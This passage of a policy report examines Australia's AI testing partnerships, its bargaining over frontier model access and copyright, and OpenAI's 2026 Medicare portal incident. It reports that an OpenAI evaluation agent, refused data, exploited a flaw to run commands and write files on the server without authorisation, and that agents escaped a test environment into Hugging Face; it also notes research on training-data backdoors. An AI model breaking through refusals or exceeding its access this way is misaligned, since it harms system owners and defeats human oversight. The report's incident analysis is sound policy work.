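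No federal memorandum of this kind with OpenAI or Google appears to be public from these months. OpenAI did sign one with the state of South Australia, as Godde reported in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*. Its other Australian agreements included one with the data centre company NEXTDC for a large computing site in Sydney, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI announces raft of partnerships with Australian companies*. Neither agreement was with the Institute, so OpenAI, whose agent got into the Medicare portal that June, had no published commitment to exchange findings with Australia's testers.

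### Britain and Canada

On 25 May 2026 Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, signed a memorandum in Canberra. Australia published its aims in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The two institutes plan to:

- share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI systems;
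- carry out joint research, including on how to measure and manage risks;
- support the international network of testing institutes.

The British account adds staff exchanges and a focus on cyberattacks. DSIT said the agreement would "open the door" to exchanges but gave no numbers or dates.

Staff exchanges may be the most valuable part for Australia. A tester can learn how to run a cyber range from a written method, but one who has run a range also knows which results to distrust, for example when a badly configured router has given the model an easy way in. A few months in London could teach an Australian tester much of this. The Institute would also save money if it could borrow British test environments instead of building its own.

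The two governments did not publicly promise that Britain would give Australia its results for any particular model. AISI's agreements with the developers may also limit what it can pass on.

Charlton said that Australia had signed its Canadian agreement in May too, but the published text is dated 5 March. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) allows the two countries' departments to exchange staff, information and evaluations, develop testing tools together and research ways to reduce the harm from deepfakes. They agreed to write a workplan within 180 days, or by about the start of September if the memorandum took effect on its publication date. Either side can end the memorandum with six months' notice.

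The Canadian memorandum does not authorise the two sides to share classified information. Each side treats what it receives as confidential and should normally warn the other before passing it on. If testers found that a model gave useful help with a chemical weapon, the details would almost certainly be classified, so the two sides could not share them under this agreement.

### The international network and its joint tests

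Australia is a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on the science of measuring AI. Australia had announced its own "Safety Institute" less than two weeks earlier, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

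The network runs joint tests in which several countries try the same methods. By November 2026 it had published three, the last in July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Australia took part in the other two but led neither.

The exercise published in February 2025 examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia drew on researchers from Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model might refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language. But a bad translation can change the request, so that the test measures the quality of the translation. Researchers who speak the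 language have to check both the questions and the answers.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents in nine languages. The same three countries led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cybersecurity. Three members, including the European Union's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

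*International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) explains that the participants used two models as agents and two as judges. In a test of this kind, the agent gets a task and tools, such as access to an email account. The judge is another model that reads the record of what the agent did and decides whether it behaved safely.

Both steps can mislead the testers. An agent that can't work out how to send an email won't leak a customer's address by email, so a weak agent can look safe. The judge may also miss a leak, especially in a language it handles badly, and people have to read a sample of the records to find out how often this happens. Evaluators need to solve these problems before anyone can trust a ranking, and the participants were mainly trying to improve their methods, so their results are of little use for deciding which agent is safest.

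This kind of work suits Australia because a country can contribute researchers and languages without having its own frontier models. But the work is slow, and no new exercise came out in the 16 months after July 2025, while developers released several generations of agents. The network could help the Australian government learn how to test a model, but the government would have to ask someone else whether a newly released model was dangerous.

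The American role in the tests also shrank. The United States helped run the 2024 pilot but took no part in the July 2025 exercise. The Australian department's list of participants in the February exercise doesn't include the United States either, though *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes an American absence only in July.

### How American results could reach Canberra

Australia has published no agreement with CAISI, and there is no other sign that one exists. The Australian AI Safety Institute's website lists its domestic partners, its work with AI companies and its role in the network, but not CAISI. The National AI Plan mentioned a planned technology agreement with the United States, which could one day include testing. In the meantime, CAISI's results could reach the Australian government in four indirect ways.

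The simplest way for Australia to follow US testing is to read what CAISI publishes. CAISI's reports on Chinese models are useful to Australia because Australians can download the same models. But the White House restricted publication in June 2026, and CAISI's findings on unreleased American models mostly stay private.

Results could also reach Australia through Britain. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that the partnership survived the change of U.S. administration. Britain could then share what it learned with Australia under their memorandum. But it would probably need American permission to pass on confidential results, and the developer's permission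 if the model was unreleased.

The Institute could also learn of CAISI's findings from developers. CAISI tells developers what it finds, and Anthropic and Microsoft both have memoranda with Australia that allow technical exchanges. A company could show the Institute any unclassified finding, but it would choose which ones to show and has an obvious reason to share the reassuring ones first.

Classified results would have to pass between intelligence agencies. ASD shares intelligence with the NSA, which runs the classified hacking benchmarks, and the Institute works with ASD. This is probably the best route for test results on cyberattacks, though outsiders can't tell how much information passes through it. Bradshaw's evidence to parliament in September showed that this route had not kept ASD well informed about misaligned behaviour.

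## July to September 2026: the Office of AI and the negotiations over access to frontier models

American test results could reach the Australian government by several routes, but none gave it a right to them. In July 2026 it started looking for something to trade. AI companies needed new sites for data centres, and Australia had land, sunshine and a stable government.

### The Office of AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented the plan, "AI in Australia's interests", in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He argued that AI companies need land, energy and computing power, so a country that can supply them can set conditions. He wanted to set them early, because the government could not reopen negotiations after companies had built whatever they liked. He compared AI with social media, where he thought the world should have acted a decade sooner.

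The conditions would go into the Australian AI Standards. Albanese planned to discuss them with state and territory leaders in August and take legislation to Parliament early in 2027. In July the conditions mostly covered the location, power and water supply of large data centres, and artists' control over their work. Albanese said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then lose the investment altogether.

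Albanese put the Office of AI in his own department, so it answers to him rather than to Ayres, the industry minister, although it works closely with both Ayres and Charlton. Other ministers remain responsible for related issues. The Attorney-General handles copyright, the Treasurer productivity, the energy minister the power supply and the communications minister the digital duty of care. The defence and home affairs ministers handle national security, working with their agencies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. A proposal to change copyright law in return for a data centre would involve at least four of these ministers, and a prime minister's office is better placed than any one of them to settle disagreements between them.

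Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) described the announcement as a reversal of the move away from regulation. Thomsons' *The Office of AI* (2026) presented the Office as a way to coordinate policy, consistent with a National AI Plan that had no AI Act and no mandatory guardrails. White & Case was right about data centre operators, who could expect binding duties for the first time. Thomsons' reading was more accurate for developers of frontier models in July, because nothing announced by then would have required them to submit a model for testing.

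The Office's job also includes helping to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The same officials therefore design rules for AI companies and try to attract those companies to Australia. They can offer an investor rules and approvals together, but they also have a reason to leave out a duty that might deter the investor, such as giving testers early access to models. The Institute has a milder version of this problem, since its parent department negotiated the memorandum with Anthropic, and that memorandum is mostly about investment.

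The Australian Academy of Science welcomed the Office but wanted more than coordination. In *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, it called for research funding, high-performance computing and a skilled workforce.

Coordination also depends on staff in each agency. Agencies were slow to appoint Chief AI Officers in May, but by 1 July only two of the 106 that needed one had missed the deadline, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). The number of appointments, including some by bodies that didn't need an officer, rose from 56 on 15 June to 113 on 29 June. The officers don't have to be technical experts, so the figures are weak evidence of whether an agency could judge a new model.

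### Who would handle a model that is good at hacking

If an American developer released a model that could break into company networks much more reliably than earlier ones, five Australian bodies would have some part in the response under the arrangements of September 2026.

| Body | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ASD | Assess the threat with its own access to models and information from allies, then advise agencies and businesses | The developer or the American government can withdraw the access |
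| The Institute | Test the model and explain the results to regulators | It can't compel the developer to provide the model |
| Department of Home Affairs | Direct federal agencies to protect their systems | Its directions don't bind AI developers |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Set conditions for agencies that want to use the model | Its committee for high-risk uses was not due to start until late 2026 |
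| Office of AI | Coordinate ministers and take any lessons into the planned legislation | Testing and security advice are not among its tasks |

ASD and Home Affairs had already done much of this in response to Mythos Preview, with ASD issuing advice in April and Home Affairs following in May. On 22 June, Stephanie Crowe, the head of ASD's cyber security centre, joined American, British and Canadian agencies in a warning to business leaders (Cyber Daily, *AI is 'rapidly transforming' cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies recommended removing unnecessary access to systems, installing security updates faster, dealing with old software, tightening control of user accounts and rehearsing the response to a break-in.

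An organisation can follow all of that advice without knowing which model an attacker has, so the government could respond before anybody had finished testing the new release. This would help because Home Affairs believes frontier AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack from days to hours. But neither Albanese's speech nor the Office's web page names a body to lead the response, and a chain of five bodies would be too slow if each waited for the one before it.

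All of these steps come after the release, so the government might learn what the model could do at the same time as everyone else.

### From "do not need" to "a matter of urgency"

In a May 2026 advisory, Home Affairs told government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". It issued the advisory under the Protective Security Policy Framework, which agencies must follow, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Home Affairs referred agencies to ASD's existing guidance, including the Essential Eight, a list of basic defences such as installing updates promptly. Government auditors had already criticised agencies over these basics.

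In its companion guidance, ASD described AI as a useful way to sort threats and respond to them faster, but only after an agency had dealt with old systems and closed off unnecessary ways in. It warned that agencies could add to their risks by introducing AI badly. This was sensible advice for a department with unpatched software, since a better model would find more flaws than its staff could fix. The advice also suited the circumstances, because ASD itself did not get access to Mythos until June.

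On 12 June, Australian customers lost access to Fable 5 because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using it. Americans lost access too, although the order was not aimed at them. According to the Queensland University of Technology's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, online AI companies know roughly where their users are but not their citizenship, so Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out. The defence minister, Richard Marles, called the controls "teething problems".

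By September the government's security officials sounded much less relaxed. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that at a parliamentary hearing on 18 September, they argued for persuading companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in Australia. Bradshaw, ASD's director-general, called access to frontier models "a matter of urgency". She wanted models hosted in Australia as a backup to the connection with the United States, and suggested that the government could force companies to let it test their newest models early and recommend safety improvements.

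Other officials had their own reasons. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, was worried about foreign "kill switches" and said the military wanted its computing, applications, data and decision making based in Australia. Cameron Gifford, of the prime minister's department, thought police would find it easier to talk to companies about threats to people's lives if those companies trained their models in Australia. Helen Wilson, of the industry department, said the Institute had already hired Australians back from Silicon Valley and that training models locally would attract more.

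The May and September positions are partly compatible. An ordinary department still gets more protection from updating its software than from buying the best model, but ASD needs the strongest models because it has to know what the strongest attackers might do. The larger change was in the government's view of supply. In May it treated access to frontier models as optional for its agencies, and in September its officials treated the possible loss of access as a security risk.

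### What local training would and would not secure

The officials listed several benefits under training, although training a model and running it are separate activities. A company could train a model in Queensland and run it from Oregon, or train one in Texas and run a copy in Sydney for Australian customers. Bradshaw's backup requires a copy that keeps running in Australia, which local training alone would not provide.

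If a fault cut the undersea cables to the United States, a local copy in an Australian data centre could go on serving ASD. But if the Commerce Department issued another order like the one in June, Anthropic would probably have to shut off the local copy too, because it is an American company wherever it keeps its servers. Thomsons likewise said that foreign regulators could still cut off access however much companies invested in Australia.

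A copy that ASD ran on its own computers would be much harder to switch off. But the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable property, and the American government could forbid the transfer. Even then, ASD's copy would fall behind as newer models appeared.

Early testing also needs its own agreement, because a developer could run a large training site in Australia without showing the Institute anything. Working in the same country might still help officials build relationships with the company's engineers. In October the parliamentary committee on AI recommended that companies give security agencies early access as a condition of training in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

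### Data centres as bargaining power

Both leading companies had large projects waiting for approval. OpenAI had joined the Australian company NEXTDC in a plan for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic had a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland, according to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. The Sydney project needed approval from New South Wales, and the Queensland project from the state and the federal Foreign Investment Review Board.

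Anthropic had also spoken to the Treasurer about investing A$21.6 billion in Australian AI infrastructure, including about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. According to Thomsons, that would roughly equal the capacity of the country's existing data centre industry. Briefing notes released in July show that Anthropic made the investment conditional on clear copyright rules and certainty about what it would owe rights holders.

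The government could offer companies sites, faster approvals, a secure legal system and a location in a Five Eyes country. In return it hoped for early access to models, computing power inside Australia, skilled jobs and spending on new electricity supply. The companies could find power and land in other countries, but only the Australian government can change Australian copyright law, so the copyright question matters more.

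Bargaining power is also more divided between federal and state governments than Albanese's speech suggested. State governments decide many of the planning questions, and they have little reason to use their influence to get ASD early access to a model. New South Wales may care more about electricity bills and local jobs. Albanese wanted national standards partly to stop companies from playing governments off against each other, but until Parliament passes them, the federal government has no general power to make early model access a condition of approving a data centre.

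The government's position also weakens after construction, because a company that promised access to get permission to build can then be less accommodating. The government would need a law or a contract with penalties to enforce the promise, and the memoranda it had signed by September were neither.

Australia earns royalties and taxes from iron ore under long-settled rules. Thomsons pointed out that no equivalent exists for hosting AI computing, so most of the profit could go abroad while Australia supplies the land, energy and water. If so, access to the models would be a larger part of what Australia gets in return, and a vague promise of access would be a bad deal.

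### The copyright obstacle

In October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the Productivity Commission's proposal for a text and data mining exception, which would have let companies train AI on copyright works without permission or payment. Australia also has no general "fair use" defence like the one AI companies rely on in American courts, so a company that trains on copyright works in Australia needs a licence.

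Which country's copyright law applies depends on where the copying happens. If a company copies a Melbourne author's novels in Texas to train a model, American law decides whether she has a claim, whereas Australian law would apply if it copied them in Queensland. Refusing the exemption therefore gives her little protection against training in Texas, and it gives the company a reason to keep training there.

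In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened there. The English High Court rejected a remaining claim in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The ruling doesn't bind Australian courts, but if they followed it, a company could run a foreign-trained model in Sydney without solving the copyright problem that prevents training there. Bradshaw's backup could then go ahead separately from the argument over artists' rights.

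Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more than that in submissions to the parliamentary inquiry in September. Anthropic accepted that the government had ruled out a broad exception and asked for "a narrow form of conditional approval", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training*. Anthropic was open to conditions that supported Australian creators. OpenAI asked for a framework that would let models learn from publicly available information. Both mentioned their infrastructure investments in Australia.

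Officials were already considering a compromise. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported that slides entitled "AI on Australian Terms" contained two options that the Attorney-General's Department had put to rights holders. Under both, companies could train on online material unless its owner had opted out, and would face penalties for ignoring an opt-out. In the first option, companies would pay a central body or make deals with the groups that collect royalties. In the second, they would only have to sign a set number of deals and would owe other creators nothing.

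Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan an exception "with an opt-out bolted on", which fits the second option well. In July, Albanese had promised artists control over the price and value of their work. Under the second option, a musician who had no deal and didn't know about the opt-out would control neither. The first option comes closer to his promise because the musician would be paid, but a central body would probably set the amount.

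Jenna Priestley, an official in the Attorney-General's Department, defended the search for a compromise at the September hearing. She said Australian creators had "very limited control and payment" when companies used their work overseas, and that bringing AI training to Australia would give the government more leverage over compensation. Her argument holds only if more creators receive payment under the new rules than under the present ones, which is doubtful under the second option.

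Ann O'Leary of OpenAI said the company could not build a training centre under current law. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters, replied that no major AI company had asked it for a licence in four years. Companies can legally buy licences, but finding and paying the owners of millions of online works would be slow and expensive. In June, Good Ancestors, the group concerned with catastrophic risks, had suggested a compromise that combined a permit for AI training with a separate fund for creators. Its chief executive described the plan in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), published in ASPI's The Strategist, and warned that companies might otherwise choose another country.

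Such a permit would be a natural place to set out testing duties. If the government granted copyright certainty before asking for model access, it would already have given up the concession the companies had pressed for hardest.

### The case for managed dependence

*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, starts from the view that Australia will rely on American models whatever it does. It proposes that Australia accept this reliance and negotiate its terms. The proposed measures include agreements with the American government and with developers, and a requirement that data centres provide Australia with the computing power to run models.

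The argument against building an Australian rival is mostly about cost and performance. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. At recent exchange rates, that is over 40 times the Australian government's four-year funding for the Institute. France, Japan, South Korea, India and others have invested billions in domestic AI, but none has produced a model that matches the leading American or Chinese ones.

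If an agency hunting for malicious software has a slightly worse model than an attacker, it may miss what the attacker's model can do. The Centre therefore wants Australia to press for priority access for allies, or for a tiered system that gives security agencies and vetted organisations the most powerful models first. It also suggests that independent experts, including the Institute, should test a model when officials worry that users can bypass its safeguards. An American official could then use published evidence to decide whether to restrict that model, and allies would have some warning.

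That last proposal would help only if the US government wanted the evidence. In June, CAISI's own evaluations had little influence on the decision to shut off Mythos and Fable, so an Australian assessment would probably have had less.

### Objections from sovereignty, cost and the off-switch

*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, published in The Strategist, says of negotiated access, "Agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty". It recommends that the government choose the areas where it cannot accept a foreign veto and end its reliance on negotiation in those areas alone. The events of June support the distinction between bargaining and sovereignty, since Australia lost access in an evening despite good relations with the United States.

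The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* goes further, proposing that Australia treat computing power as critical infrastructure, require foreign technology companies to reserve part of their Australian data centres for the country, and build a model it owns. The government could reserve capacity cheaply if it did so before approving the projects. Five per cent of Anthropic's proposed 1.4 gigawatts would be 70 megawatts, which Australia could use to run another model if Washington withdrew access to the American ones.

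An Australian model would be more expensive and, as the title indicates, would not be at the frontier. But because Australia would control it, it could keep a government call centre or a hospital's records system running when a foreign service went down, which makes it better insurance for everyday services than managed dependence. It would be much less useful to ASD, which needs to know what the newest models can do, so managed dependence suits ASD better. The government could pay for both if it kept the Australian model modest.

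Adapting an open-weight model would be cheaper than training one from scratch, because another company has already paid for most of the work. But the best downloadable models are Chinese, and CAISI found some of them less secure than American ones. Another risk is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves and that nobody can easily test for. According to The Strategist's *Australia's copyright framework is a sovereign AI decision*, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant one. The article adds that the United States and other Five Eyes governments can legally compel technology companies to give them access for intelligence purposes, so choosing an allied supplier reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

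Local technology companies also objected to the emphasis on American firms for commercial reasons. They told a parliamentary hearing in October that the government should buy more from Australian suppliers, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). The companies would benefit from such a policy, and it could provoke a trade dispute with the United States, which supplies the frontier models.

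Relations with Washington were already tense. The Trump administration objected to the under-16 social media ban and described Australia's plans to make platforms responsible for user safety as "censorship". If Australia needs American permission each time a powerful model comes out, Washington could ask for changes to those laws in return.

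## June to November 2026: the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal and the rapid review

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into one of the Australian government's data portals. Officials did not know this while they were negotiating for access to American models, and OpenAI reported it only in September. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the events day by day.

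### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models searched the internet for answers to questions about Australia. One agent had to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for training and evaluation, and it lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products.

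The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal health statistics agency, and failed. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal researchers use to look up totals and averages. Albanese and others give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

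According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with routine requests for statistics. When the portal refused it some of the information, the agent found a weakness and used it to get in. The weakness let the agent run instructions on the server through the public interface, so it did not need a stolen password. Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the break-in to scaling a fence. Albanese said the portal's blocks were plainly telling the agent "no".

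According to Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT*, ASD concluded that the agent had found the vulnerabilities on its own and attempted further actions without direct human authorisation. OpenAI agreed that its models "took actions we did not intend".

The cyber ranges that CAISI and Britain's AISI use would not have revealed this tendency, because testers there instruct a model to attack, whereas OpenAI had asked its agent only for a statistic. The design of the evaluation may also have mattered, because if OpenAI scored only the final answer, an agent that accepted the refusal would have scored no better than one that never looked for the statistic.

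### What the agent took, and from how many systems

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or given itself lasting access. Publicly, OpenAI mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names as examples of what the agent had accessed. Services Australia, however, said that the agent had written "files", in the plural, to an internal server.

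ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* noted that the portal held no patient data, which is the best evidence that the agent took none. OpenAI's own finding is weaker evidence because the company was investigating itself. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", which is a fair description of the stolen information. But an intruder who can write to a server may do more damage than one who can only read from it, and the same behaviour on a system with patient records would have been far more serious.

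Accounts of how many systems were involved also differ. Albanese named three other websites that the agent may have visited, run by Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said the agent's dealings with all three appeared "entirely normal" and that it had seen only public information there. The Guardian counted four systems, the Medicare portal and three others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of news reports compiled partly by AI, gives the number as three. The government wrote in November that the agent "had infiltrated government websites", in the plural.

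Counting break-ins and visits separately resolves most of this disagreement. The public evidence supports one break-in and visits to three other sites. Marles's description still understates what the agent did, since the documents tabled in November show that it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### Ninety-two days

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in three months after it happened.

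| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no record of the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI has a record but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The boundary between the first two stages is approximate because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and may have known about it earlier.

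In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour and found the Medicare break-in, which it might otherwise have found much later or not at all. OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts".

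OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, mid-morning on 9 September in California. The company sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public and offered to brief the agency's staff. OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites.

Services Australia's security team did not find the email until 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. Staff began to verify the weakness on Monday while working on repairs, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September with help from their penetration testers, who break into systems to find flaws. That day the agency told ASD's cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the coordinator's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email.

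The email therefore went unread for almost 36 hours. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said in November that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. If so, checking once a day is too slow for an inbox that receives reports of flaws.

On 18 September, Bradshaw complained to the parliamentary inquiry about how ASD learned of abnormal AI behaviour. By then her agency's cyber centre had known about the Medicare portal incident for three days, but the prime minister's office had not yet heard. Once government staff knew, they worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before ministers were ready to.

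Albanese made the break-in public in September while in New York. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that using a public mailbox to report it was unacceptable. Charlton said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report that relays ABC News. OpenAI had more direct contacts in the government. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, although it isn't clear whether Altman knew about the break-in then.

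### Why nobody had to be told

OpenAI broke no reporting rule by waiting, because none applied to it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech article, notes that companies alone decided whether to disclose such incidents. Australia's reporting duties for data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure apply to the organisation whose data or systems are affected, so they work only if that organisation notices. Services Australia began investigating the portal only after it read OpenAI's email.

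Australia also had no oversight of the test. OpenAI designed and ran it abroad on an unreleased model, which Australia first encountered when the agent contacted Australian servers. Even a duty to test models before release would not have helped unless it also covered developers' internal use.

Criminal law is no easier to apply. The federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system. The prosecution must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The Code covers conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so OpenAI's location would not in itself prevent a charge. Intention is harder to prove, because the agent is not a person and OpenAI's staff apparently intended only to evaluate it.

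A court can attribute intention to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, including through a corporate culture that tolerated it. But an employee, an officer or someone who is legally the company's agent must normally have carried out the act itself. In 2025 the Productivity Commission asked whether the law might treat an AI model as such an agent, but did not settle the matter.

Several people commented on whether OpenAI had committed a crime, but no court or prosecutor has decided the question:

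- Marles said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". The government's taskforce was to examine this, and Albanese said it would consider a referral to police.
- Government sources told ABC News that a breach of Australian law was unlikely on a preliminary view, according to The Insider.
- HeadTopics states flatly that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.
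- In November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

The police answer says little about whether any law was broken, because it was based on the lack of a complaint, not on an assessment of the evidence. The government was the obvious body to complain, but it did not, and it published no legal advice explaining why. It is therefore more accurate to call the legality unclear than to say no law was broken, although a conviction would be difficult because it would require proof of intention.

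### OpenAI's apology and its critics

OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, conceding that it "should have handled our response better". It also acknowledged that its agents' activity had been more extensive than it first understood, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026). OpenAI called the episode a "new kind of cyber incident", not a hack or an attack. This wording suits its legal interest, since "attack" suggests intention. But Services Australia still had to confirm the weakness, repair the portal and investigate what the agent had done, as it would have after a criminal break-in.

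Altman admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, and the company postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the incident became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. OpenAI also gave the affected organisations technical information to help them investigate and fix vulnerabilities. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry into AI. The postponement is a stronger safeguard than an apology, but its timing doesn't prove that the Medicare incident caused it.

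In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. They have a commercial reason to support one, because without a common rule, a company that reports its failures looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet.

Several Australian AI experts wanted prosecutors to charge OpenAI. Toby Walsh, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because such wealthy companies are "almost impossible to fine" enough to matter. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.

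Some of the criticism also applies to the government. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site for public data. In 2025, 59 per cent of federal entities told ASD that old technology was affecting their ability to implement key security controls. An up-to-date portal might have kept the agent out, but the agent would still have tended to look for ways around refusals, which would have been just as much of a problem at the next website with a flaw.

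### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review and published its *Terms of Reference* on 24 September. It worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The government's November announcement also listed the Office of AI. The reviewers had to determine whether existing laws, governance and ways of sharing information were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI.

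No independent outsider is on this list, and Services Australia helped to review events that included its own slow response. The department in charge of the review also houses the Office of AI, which was trying to attract the leading AI companies to Australia. These agencies had the best access to the evidence and could work quickly, but outsiders need to see the findings to judge whether the agencies were hard enough on themselves.

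On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the report and its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Details of an unrepaired weakness would be a good reason for secrecy, but the government could probably have published a timeline and its legal analysis without them. The public can't check Marles's statement that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections".

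The terms of reference set out five areas for recommendations. The table sorts the main proposals into those areas, using accounts from EconoTimes, Bot Mutiny and HeadTopics.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Consider mandatory deadlines for AI safety reports (recommendation 3), and explore protections for those who report (recommendation 4) |
| Coordination within government | Clarify how agencies should report and escalate vulnerabilities and incidents, and check by the end of 2026 how AI could affect the hazards in national crisis plans |
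| Dealings with AI companies | Encourage frontier developers to establish research, training and safety work in Australia |
| Law and enforcement | Consider reforms to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence (recommendation 8) |
| Government systems | Train staff in AI, strengthen basic defences, and shut down or isolate systems that do not need an internet connection |

The review also proposed that the Australian AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. Given the Institute's budget, that could become an argument for more funding, though the recommendation doesn't include any.

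The proposals for agencies are the easiest to carry out because they need no new law and no cooperation from a foreign company. Faster escalation could have avoided most of the nine days the government lost. Putting fewer systems online would give agents fewer targets, but a statistics portal has to be online to be useful, so agencies would need to isolate it from their internal systems.

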